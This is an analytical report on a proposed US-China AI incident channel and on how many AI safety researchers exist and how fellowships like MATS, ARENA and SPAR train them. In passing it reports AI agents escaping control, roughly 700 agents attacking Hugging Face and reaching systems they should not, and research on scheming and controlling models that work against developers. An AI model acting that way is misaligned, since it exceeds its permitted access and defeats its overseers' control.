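A channel for AI incidents could help even if the two governments distrust each other. Sun, interviewed in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), argues that it requires them only to recognise that they share vulnerabilities. He says designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. The governments have published none of these. In September, Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, described the hotline as still conceptual, according to Huxiu, and in November Bessent was still speaking of an agreement to establish it.

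The threshold for an alert may be the hardest part to agree on. Huxiu cites American press reports that the channel is for incidents that could seriously threaten national security, such as AI sabotage, technology leaks, attacks on critical infrastructure and cases involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A high threshold makes sense because officials would soon stop treating alerts as urgent if they received several every day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day, and most did no real damage.

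But a high threshold could also exclude dangerous cases. The chatbot's report about the cargo ship involved no sabotage, leak or attack on infrastructure, and nothing happened. Washington would also have been reluctant to tell Beijing that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a software error, since doing so would have revealed how its analysts work.

The governments must also decide who applies the threshold. If each side judges for itself, either can stay silent by calling an incident minor. If one side writes the definition, the other may see the channel as a means of pressure, which is how Huxiu explains China's caution. A workable compromise might be a short common list of events that require a call, with each government free to report anything else it considers serious. The list could include unauthorised action by an AI agent against the other country's power grid without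 either side revealing much.

Staff matter as much as equipment. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI channel would need people on duty at all hours who can understand a technical report and quickly reach someone with the authority to act. These officials would also depend on companies for information. When about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the relevant records were on the companies' systems. If the target had been a Chinese platform, the American government could not have warned Beijing until someone told it about the attack. Lim and Kok note that the proposal has so far left out the private sector.

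The two sides would then need a procedure for what follows an alert. In the first message, the sender could identify the affected systems and say whether the incident is still going on and whether it had intended the incident. The receiver would confirm receipt, and both would agree on when to speak again and which technical records to exchange. They might also promise not to retaliate for a short period while engineers investigate. Joint exercises like those Xiao proposes would show where the procedure fails.

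Even a good procedure can't prove that the caller is telling the truth, because a government that had launched a cyberattack could call it an accident. An alert that arrives before the victim has noticed anything is more credible than an explanation afterwards, and technical records that the victim can compare with its own would help further. The channel is therefore best suited to the danger Xiao describes, an accident that looks like an attack.

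### Obstacles to closer cooperation

Responsibility for AI is split among several agencies in each country and has shifted since 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at Geneva, but the Treasury now leads it. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the emergency channel, it referred them to other authorities, and the commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had discussed AI in the trade consultations. The armed forces are working on their own memorandum. An incident such as the one with the cargo ship would concern soldiers, diplomats and AI engineers, and it isn't clear which of them would answer a call.

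Including AI in the trade talks means that senior officials discuss it regularly, but it also ties the AI dialogue to disputes about tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could too.

Each government also suspects that the other wants to use safety to win the race. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The method, distillation, trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. China called the accusation groundless. Its officials still came to New York for talks twelve days later, but the dispute makes an exchange on testing harder. An American laboratory that believes a rival is copying its models will hesitate to explain how it gets the best performance out of them.

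China's main demand at Geneva was relief from export controls, which the United States is still not willing to negotiate. The US Trade Representative said in September that chip controls were not part of the discussions, and Singer argues that the United States should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened the controls again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. American safety proposals can look to the Chinese government like another way to keep China behind.

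Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials argue talks would benefit the United States by giving it insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it could make Chinese scientists more guarded, especially if they expect American colleagues to pass on what they hear.

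On 16 October, China's commerce ministry published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplify licences for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

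The exemption protects the most common kind of scientific exchange, reading and building on each other's published work. It would probably help less with joint projects, because collaborators share code, failed experiments and unfinished results long before they publish. If any of that fell under one of the 23 headings, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence before sharing it. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The effect on joint projects depends largely on how officials treat safety tools that resemble the tools used to build agents, such as an environment for testing them.

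### The distance from joint research

Joint research would require the two countries to agree on a question, assign scientists and computers to it, and settle who owns the results and what each side may withhold. The governments have announced nothing that does any of this. The AI dialogue is for exchanging views, the incident channel is for emergencies, and Bessent still described the exchange of testing practice as something expected in his November speech. Participants in the unofficial dialogues have gone further in some ways by writing definitions and technical statements together, but they have no access to secret models and can't commit a government to anything.

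As a modest next step, each country could run the same test on its own models, with its own staff, and the two could then discuss why their results differed. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Anthropic apparently reached similar results without such an arrangement, but a common method would show whether they had measured the same thing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could give officials a date and a list of tests then.

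## How many safety researchers there are, and which kinds are missing

If China and the United States agreed to run the same safety test, each would need people who could design it, draw out a model's full abilities and interpret the results. Nobody keeps a register of people with these skills, and counts of technical safety researchers range from about 600 to nearly 10,000, mainly because some cover only the staff of specialist organisations and others include anyone who has written a conference paper on AI safety.

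### Staff of safety organisations

Safety researchers are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that in 2022 the field had about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. A September 2025 update estimated about 600 FTEs in technical research and 500 in other work, or 1,100 in total.

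A search for organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute a lot to it found 70 technical groups and 45 non-technical ones. The number of people working on safety at each is a guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Britain's AI Security Institute had the most technical staff, with 50. Anthropic had 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. More than half of the technical groups had five people or fewer.

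The author then fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff in each year since 2010, which gave growth of 21% a year. At that rate the field doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.21 ≈ 3.6 years,

and by 2030 it would have

600 × 1.21⁵ ≈ 1,560 technical FTEs.

This projection is weak, partly because its figures for earlier years are based on the assumption that every organisation has had its 2025 number of staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. This inflates the early counts and makes growth look slower than it was. The two headline counts, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26% a year, which would give about 1,900 people by 2030. But they aren't comparable, because the 2025 list includes older organisations that the 2022 list missed.

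The method also has a poor record. The 2022 curve predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but the new list had 620, so the forecast was more than a fifth too low after only three years. A curve drawn through past hiring leaves out what made the hiring possible, such as money and people to train recruits.

The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is harder still to interpret. There was certainly some growth, since the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to more than 300. But the estimates for policy groups depend heavily on who counts as working on safety. A commenter on the 2022 count said CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had well under ten safety-focused researchers, but it has 20 in the 2025 list.

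People in the field raised the more basic objection that the exercise counts people at organisations known for safety. It therefore misses many academics who do safety research without belonging to such an organisation or using the label, and others who spend only part of their time on it. Some listed teams were also undercounted. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley was listed with 10 technical FTEs, but one of its researchers put the figure at about 18.

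Few Chinese groups appear on either list. The technical list has one, a ten-person team at Peking University, and the non-technical list has four, with about 35 people in total. A search mainly through English-language networks could easily miss a Chinese laboratory whose staff describe their work as trustworthy AI or *anquan*.

Some errors also inflate the count. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 full-time-equivalent staff, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. For technical staff, though, most of the known errors are omissions. One reader extrapolated from past revisions and suggested the true number was 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

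### Papers and their authors

A count of publications includes the academics that a list of organisations misses. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown, tracks articles by the country of their authors' institutions. The figures in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. "Top-cited" means roughly the most-cited tenth of each year's articles.

| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles |
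|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| **China** | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| **Germany** | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| **United Kingdom** | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| **India** | 2,327 | 1,481% | 100 |

China has under 2% of the technical staff on the 2025 list but 12% of these articles and 16% of the top-cited ones. Tsinghua University has more top-cited articles than any other institution. A government looking for Chinese partners would therefore find far more in universities than the list of safety organisations suggests.

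However, many of these articles have little to do with AGI. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition, meant to capture anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. Even by that definition, safety made up only about 2% of AI research up to 2023. The database also leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so China's true share may be higher.

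Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition of safety research, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Silva counted papers across the whole field in order to study how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities. A language model was used to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

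On these figures, the number of safety papers roughly doubled every year, while the number of staff at safety organisations grew by 21% to 26%. This is probably because more people are writing about safety, many of them perhaps only once, and not because each researcher became so much more productive. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of authors explains nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers.

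In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 9,634 authors at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 whose relevant papers were all about safety. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers. Another 2,328 repeat authors had mixed safety with AI ethics. The definition is again wider than Silva's, since it includes work on making ordinary models robust, and two papers in six years is well short of full-time work. The repeat authors are still a better guide to the size of the academic field than the 9,634. Nobody knows how many of them also work for the listed organisations, so the two counts can't simply be added together.

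There is no reliable count of AI safety researchers for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of everything its author could find on hiring in the field, searched for one in the spring and ended by calling for someone to produce it. In April the organisers of a new training programme wrote of "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles, but didn't give a source. A few thousand is plausible if it includes academics who work on safety regularly. That is still tiny compared with the wider industry, where CSET found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. The number of postings isn't the number of people employed, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

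### Topics with few researchers

The same sources suggest which subjects have few researchers. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as intended) account for 72% of the safety papers in Silva's sample. Only 28 of 2,182 papers cover four subjects much closer to the worst dangers: scheming and deception (14), tests for dangerous capabilities (11), methods for controlling a model that may be working against its developers (2) and biological risk (1).

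These figures don't show how many people work on each topic. The 2025 list has 100 FTEs at three organisations that specialise in evaluations (the AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research), and ten at Redwood Research, which works on control. Such groups often publish reports on their own websites, and a survey of conferences doesn't include those reports. Silva also gave each paper a single main topic, so a red-teaming paper that touched on deception would count only as red-teaming.

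The low numbers partly reflect how universities train researchers. Doctoral students choose topics based in part on what conferences accept and what their supervisors know, and few academic supervisors seem to publish on control or dangerous capabilities. Some of this work also requires access to the strongest models, or knowledge of weapons that nobody should publish. A country that relied on its universities alone would probably train many interpretability researchers and hardly anyone to test whether models could help make bioweapons.

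### Too few supervisors

Employers complain more about a shortage of experienced researchers than about a shortage in particular topics. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described many talented juniors trying to enter the field and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, so an organisation with money to spare may still be unable to grow.

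This makes organisations extremely selective. If nobody has time to train a recruit, the recruit must be able to choose a worthwhile problem and work on it alone. Interviewees called this ability "research taste", and thought it perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. It is also hard to judge from a CV, so employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted.

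MATS distinguishes between researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda ("Iterators"), those who start new lines of research ("Connectors") and those who manage projects and help others do more ("Amplifiers"). Employers mostly wanted Iterators at the time, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine work. This is a forecast, and MATS hadn't formally checked how accurate its similar report from 2024 had been.

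The interviews gathered impressions rather than measurements, and MATS has a stake in the subject because its fellowship supplies junior researchers to these employers. But MATS gains little by reporting that employers can't absorb them, which makes the main finding more believable. The 2026 review reaches the same conclusion, though partly because it draws heavily on MATS's publications.

METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) ("Unable to recruit even at $500,000 a year"), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000 a year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said METR could raise the money to become many times larger, but the supply of people held it back. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, up from 31 in the 2025 list, so it had apparently grown more slowly than the field as a whole.

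The evidence from job advertisements is less consistent. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most AI posts on the careers organisation's job board were for people with one to nine years' experience, and that relatively few were senior. By contrast, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found that about 46% of 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations in June 2026 had an explicitly senior title, while 6%, or four posts, were open to people at the start of their careers. The market may have shifted between the two studies, but their samples are too different to show whether it did. Both sources add that employers often fill senior posts through their networks without advertising them, so advertisements probably understate the demand for experienced people.

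### How supervision limits growth

A small model makes the supervision problem clearer. Suppose each senior researcher supervises k juniors at a time, training takes T years, and a share r of the juniors eventually become seniors. Each senior then produces rk/T new seniors a year. If a share a of the seniors leave the field each year, the number of seniors grows at about

rk/T − a.

In a hypothetical field, 100 seniors each supervise three juniors for three years, so 100 of the 300 juniors finish each year. If 30% of those become seniors and 10% of the existing seniors leave, the field gains 30 seniors and loses 10, so it grows by 20% a year. These numbers are invented, and the result is close to the real field's estimated growth only because the values are convenient. The next table changes one value at a time.

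| Illustrative case | Juniors per senior (k) | Years of training (T) | Share who become seniors (r) | Seniors who leave each year (a) | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| One more junior each, equally well taught | 4 | 3 | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Twice as many juniors, half as likely to succeed | 6 | 3 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Faster training | 3 | 2 | 30% | 10% | 35% |
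| More seniors leave | 3 | 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% |

The number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. Once every senior has a full group, more applicants can help only if they let the seniors choose better juniors, which would raise r. Larger groups don't necessarily help either. In the third case, the seniors teach twice as many people but produce no more successors, which is the loss of quality that MATS's interviewees wanted to avoid.

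The formula is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the time training takes. This year's new seniors began training three years ago, when there were fewer seniors to teach them. Allowing for that lowers growth in the starting case from 20% to about 14% a year. The formula also leaves out the research that seniors give up to teach. A field that trains as fast as it can will therefore do less research in the meantime.

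Organisations could also recruit experienced researchers from other fields. Bringing in ten each year for every 100 seniors they had would raise growth by ten percentage points, as much as giving every senior a fourth junior, and without the three-year wait. A research manager, who keeps projects on track and looks after the juniors' progress, could raise k without lowering r. According to the 2026 review, research managers are among the hardest people to find, even though they needn't be outstanding researchers themselves.

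Keeping senior researchers matters as much as adding them, but the right value of *a* depends on whether one is counting a single organization's staff or the whole field's. When an AI company hires a supervisor away from a nonprofit, the nonprofit loses a teacher, but the field loses one only if that person stops training people or stops working on safety.

Nobody has measured r or T for safety research. Fellowships publish the share of their alumni who stay in the field, but staying is much easier than becoming able to supervise others. A funder that wanted to know how fast the field can grow would have to follow the same people for five years or more.

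### Managers, operations staff and security specialists

Some of the hardest posts to fill are outside research. 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, who said they had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who understood AI (Conor Barnes, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, 2025).

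Employers lacked Mandarin speakers and Europeans who also knew about AI safety, though neither group is rare. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, would need staff who know both Mandarin and AI safety. Citizenship matters because many government posts are closed to foreigners. A training programme could teach the necessary AI safety fairly quickly. Several of the leaders said that a short course or fellowship can give a capable person enough background for most roles outside technical research, and that one to three years of policy experience is often enough to be useful.

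Knowledge of government is harder to teach because people learn it mostly by working there. The employers MATS interviewed said that technically strong candidates for governance jobs often didn't know which agencies existed, how a legislature differs from an executive, or how officials actually make policy. But the evidence on governance hiring is thin. MATS conducted fewer interviews in that area, and the 2026 review's conclusions about policy were its least certain.

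Operations staff handle contracts, recruitment, finance and other administrative work. The review separates jobs such as finance and law, which people can do well without knowing much about AI, from jobs such as running a research programme, which usually require some knowledge of the field. Experienced heads of operations and chiefs of staff are the scarcest. One such vacancy can hold up many other hires, because an organisation can't safely take on ten more researchers without someone to organise recruitment and payroll.

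The organisers of the new training programme mentioned above reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract at most five qualified applicants out of hundreds. The organisers had a reason to stress this gap because they were recruiting for a programme to fix it, but the survey of 38 leaders also suggests that it exists. The shortage isn't universal. The leader of one small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was no longer a serious problem there after a personal recommendation led to a suitable candidate.

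One cause of the shortage of managers is that most training programmes select for research. People who would make good managers either try to become researchers or don't get in, and organisations then promote researchers to run things. Opinions differ on how bad that is. An experienced hiring manager argued that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, whereas a professional manager may never learn enough of the technical side to set priorities. That is a good reason to choose research leads from among researchers, but a poor reason to put scientists in charge of administrative work such as payroll.

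The field is also short of security specialists, who protect model weights from theft and keep agents under test from reaching systems they shouldn't, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. The review reports that nearly half of the posts that AI companies advertised on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for information security skills, and that very few programmes train people for this work. New programmes are appearing, such as M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals that *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists among the additions for November. Unlike research taste, security skills are common outside AI safety, so safety organisations could recruit people who already have them, though they would have to compete with banks and technology companies.

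### Whether "shortage" is the right word

An employer normally has a shortage when it can't fill posts at the pay it offers, and METR is in that position. But the field doesn't look short of people when a single job attracts hundreds of applicants. In 2026 many safety organisations had plenty of applicants and still couldn't fill their posts.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters inside it. The professionals averaged about 15 years' experience in areas such as law, government and technology. One organisation received 670 applications for a single position. Another regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed clearly good enough to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire.

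The employers' caution is partly reasonable. Reading 670 applications takes 56 hours at five minutes each, and cutting that to 30 seconds each brings the total under six hours but leaves time for little more than looking for familiar names and programmes. AI has made it easy to write a CV that matches the advertisement perfectly, and some candidates couldn't discuss the experience listed on theirs. One organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate did very well. A bad appointment also harms a small team more than a large company.

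Employers nevertheless cause some of the difficulty themselves. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions about values that depended on which events candidates had attended and what vocabulary they used, which reflect belonging to the community rather than being good at the job. Several people told a public health professional that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety, although policy employers say that government experience is what they lack. The applicants' accounts come from people who were struggling to get in, and those who found a job quickly were less likely to be interviewed, but the evidence about the screening questions comes from the hiring side. Together, the accounts suggest that more experienced people are available than the number of unfilled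 posts would imply.

The shortage is clearest among senior safety researchers and research managers, since high pay has not produced enough of them and each takes years to train. Suitable heads of operations and security specialists exist elsewhere, and much of the problem is recognising the good ones and persuading them to move. Junior researchers are mostly not in short supply. Fellowships alone expect to train more than 2,000 people in 2026, but these people lack posts and supervisors. Some large organisations do have supervisors available, but MATS was told that internal limits on headcount prevented hiring.

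These differences affect what a government should pay for. Another introductory course would mainly add applicants for the four posts in 69 that are entry-level. Funding a research manager at a university group or testing institute would let its existing researchers take on more students. A six-month paid placement for an experienced security engineer could fill a post that new graduates cannot.

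## Short courses and fellowships

A newcomer to technical safety research usually starts with an introductory course, then takes a technical bootcamp, works part-time on a supervised project, wins a full-time fellowship and looks for a first job. Well-known programmes for the first four stages are, in order, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course, ARENA (2026), SPAR and MATS (2026). Many people skip stages or take them in a different order.

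| Programme | Length | Recent intake | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BlueDot course** | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | More than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022 | Free teaching online |
| **ARENA** | Four or five weeks full-time in London | 27 in summer 2026 | Free teaching, travel, housing and food, but no stipend |
| **SPAR** | Three months part-time, remote | More than 130 projects in spring 2026 | A mentor for 2–10 hours a week |
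| **MATS** | 12 weeks full-time, mainly in Berkeley or London | About 120 offers for summer 2026 | A mentor, $6,400 a month, computing power, housing, meals and travel |

### From first course to first job

BlueDot's course has six units. In each, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion with an expert. The course's thirty hours are enough to learn what safety researchers work on, but not enough to become a safety researcher. BlueDot began as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021. It grew from 400 participants in 2022 to 3,500 in 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.

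BlueDot Impact advertises on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, yet BlueDot counts only "100s" of them on its course page as now working on making AI go well. Both figures could be right if the 25% covers only recent graduates, or if "impactful roles" includes jobs outside AI safety.

ARENA teaches engineering, and participants mostly program in pairs. They build a small language model from scratch, look for the parts of it that produce a given behaviour, train agents by reinforcement learning and write their own evaluations, then spend a week on a project. On average, the 26 people who finished in June 2026 rated their own skill in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, and guessed that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One participant thought the main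 benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

The same skills are useful for building more capable AI, so ARENA selects people partly on how likely they are to go into safety. It advertises mainly where people already know about the subject.

SPAR pairs newcomers with researchers who want help on a project. It asks the newcomers for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months, which even at the upper end is less than seven weeks of full-time work. A student or engineer can therefore try research without leaving their degree or job. SPAR typically wants mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow. This makes more supervisors available, but most will be far less experienced than the senior researchers employers say they lack.

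MATS is much more expensive. A fellow on a technical track can use up to $16,000 of computing power a month, so the stipend and computing alone could cost $67,200 per fellow over 12 weeks. Each fellow joins a small group under one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, and 36 fellows stayed on for an extension. By 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

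Some AI companies offer fellowships too. BlueDot lists one of them, Anthropic Fellows, alongside MATS as a next step for its graduates. But fellowships prepare people better for some safety jobs at these companies than for others. MATS Research learned from interviews with employers that companies separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. Engineers who do the product work have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can learn this only at a leading company, and the companies mostly give these jobs to their own engineers, so former fellows compete mainly for the research jobs.

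### Selection

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The best-known programmes are a little less selective. In 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and made either 30 or 35 offers (its own counts differ), or 5–6%. MATS made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applicants, also 5–6%, and its advice page, *Getting into the MATS Program*, gives a usual range of 4–7%. In autumn 2025, SPAR accepted 13% of people who applied to one or two projects and 33% of those who applied to between six and ten.

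Evidence from MATS suggests that programmes can't reliably pick the best applicants, which makes a low acceptance rate matter more. *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned working analysis from May 2026 that appeared outside MATS's website, compared fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Applicants who did well on a commercial coding test were more likely to get in, but in three successive cohorts, admitted fellows' test results had almost no relation to their mentors' ratings.

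Other information helped somewhat. According to the part of the analysis on mentor ratings, applications could explain less than 25% of the differences between fellows, but its own figures for the three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. These figures are imprecise because each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows. The analysis concludes that selectors can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the strongest applicants is "largely guesswork".

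These results probably make selection look worse than it is, because MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected. A commenter on *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* illustrates this problem with the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. GRE scores usually don't predict who does best among admitted students, but that doesn't mean a university should ignore them, since applicants with very low scores might have done badly if admitted.

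Even fairly good selection rejects many of the best applicants when places are scarce. Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, ability and application scores both follow a bell curve, and scores explain a quarter of the variation in ability (a correlation of 0.5). About 30 of the 120 most able applicants would get in, compared with six or seven in a lottery. If the correlation were 0.7, about 48 would get in.

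Those 72 or 90 people can apply again or go elsewhere, so they aren't necessarily lost. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it often accepts those who have applied several times. But rejected applicants don't know how close they came unless the programme tells them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling applicants when they met the standard and were rejected only for lack of space, and letting near misses go straight to the interview stage at similar programmes. It also reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Given how unreliable the rankings are, a programme with empty places should probably lower its threshold a little.

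### What the placement figures show

MATS reports that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded organisations in the field. On its application page, MATS gives a more recent figure of 75% for those who graduated before 2026. This figure may be lower only because recent graduates have had less time to find work.

These rates are high for a 12-week programme, but they don't show how many people MATS brought into the field. MATS chooses applicants who are already committed to safety and have often done research, and many of them would have entered the field without it. ARENA is unusually open about a similar problem in its report. Six of its 26 graduates had full-time safety jobs waiting for them, but all six had received their offers before the course began. ARENA could have advertised these jobs as a 23% placement rate within four months,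 although the course led to none of them.

Programmes also count the same people. ARENA's call for applicants mentions alumni who went on to the MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal fellowships. If someone takes BlueDot's course, attends ARENA, becomes a MATS fellow and joins Apollo Research, then BlueDot, ARENA and MATS can each report a success even though the field has gained only one researcher.

People counted as working on safety do not always have jobs. MATS found that 61% of fellows were working full-time on safety within five months of finishing the extension that followed the winter 2023–24 programme. A third of fellows were doing independent research, 22% were taking doctorates, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 17% had not found employment.

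MATS (2024) asked alumni of its first four programmes what would have happened without it. Of the 72 who replied, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. Seventy-eight per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. A founder of another organisation, Timaeus, thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

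The answers are useful for finding out how a programme helps, but people are poor judges of what they would have done without it. The total also combines "possibly" with "probably", which is a stronger answer. The 72 respondents were only 46% of the roughly 157 eligible alumni, and about 56 of them were working on alignment. If none of the alumni who didn't respond were working on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to answer.

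The same unsigned analysis also reports a later survey of what alumni thought they had gained from MATS in 2025. Better research or technical skills came first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills make a fellow more useful in any job, but a stronger CV mostly helps them beat other candidates. If the number of posts is fixed, someone else misses out. The stronger CV helps the field only if it leads employers to choose better people or makes them willing to hire more.

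A fairer test would compare fellows with people who nearly got in. MATS could fill 60 places by lottery from 120 applicants close to the threshold, then check what both groups were doing two years later. It can't rank these applicants reliably anyway, so the lottery would do little harm to its selection. If 80% of the winners and 55% of the losers were working on safety, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the losers would join other fellowships in the meantime, so the test would measure how much MATS adds to the alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to expand it.

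### More fellows than posts

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expected between 2,000 and 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Governance fellowships may add several hundred more, including places at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where GovAI had a record 74 fellows in 2025. The September 2025 count of safety organisations, by contrast, found about 620 technical staff and estimated growth of 21% a year, which would create only

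620 × 0.21 ≈ 130 new posts.

That leaves about 17 fellows for each post. Part of the gap must come from how people count. The table below starts from 2,250 fellows, the middle of the estimate, and adds one generous assumption at a time to narrow the gap.

| Assumption added | Fellows a year | Openings a year | Fellows per opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,250 | 130 | 17 |
| People finish an average of 1.5 fellowships in the year | 1,500 | 130 | 12 |
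| The true number of technical staff is 1,200 | 1,500 | 252 | 6 |
| Staff numbers grow by 40% a year | 1,500 | 480 | 3 |
| A tenth of staff leave each year and employers replace them | 1,500 | 600 | 2.5 |

Some people take part in more than one programme. Eight of ARENA's 26 graduates came to it from safety work or another fellowship, and a part-time SPAR project leaves room for a second programme in the same year. But nobody has published a figure for this overlap across the whole field, and the 1.5 is a guess. Even if everyone finished two fellowships, there would still be more than 1,000 people for 130 posts.

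There is better evidence that the count misses some work. One reader of the count suggested a range of up to 1,200, but even that figure leaves out most independent researchers and doctoral students. These two groups made up more than half of the MATS extension fellows, so for many people a fellowship leads to a grant or a degree. This delays their job search until the grant or degree ends, when they will compete with newer fellows.

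Faster growth is possible, and some employers have the money for it. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 to expand its research and its programmes for newcomers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But METR grew slowly even though it could raise the money, and the field seems to have far too few senior supervisors for growth of 40%.

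On the assumptions in the table, 900 people a year still have no opening to fill. Some of them leave the field, but this explanation has the least evidence because people who leave seldom answer alumni surveys. The 80% that MATS reports can't easily hold for everyone. If it did, 1,200 of the 1,500 would be working on safety after their fellowships, as many as the whole assumed technical staff, and the field would double every year. Safety papers at leading conferences roughly doubled each year up to 2025, so the amount of safety work may have grown at about that rate, but the number of paid posts almost certainly hasn't.

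*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also questions whether the 80% figure applies across the field. It reports a similar figure for several other programmes, but predicts lower rates for short or remote ones and for those that admit people less committed to safety. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. At 120 fellows each, that would be 360 people, about a sixth of the fellows expected to finish that year. Most fellows in 2026 attended shorter, cheaper or less well-known programmes, and there is no record of what happened to most of them. Most likely, a minority found posts, a larger number went into degrees, independent research or another fellowship, and many of the rest returned to what they were doing before.

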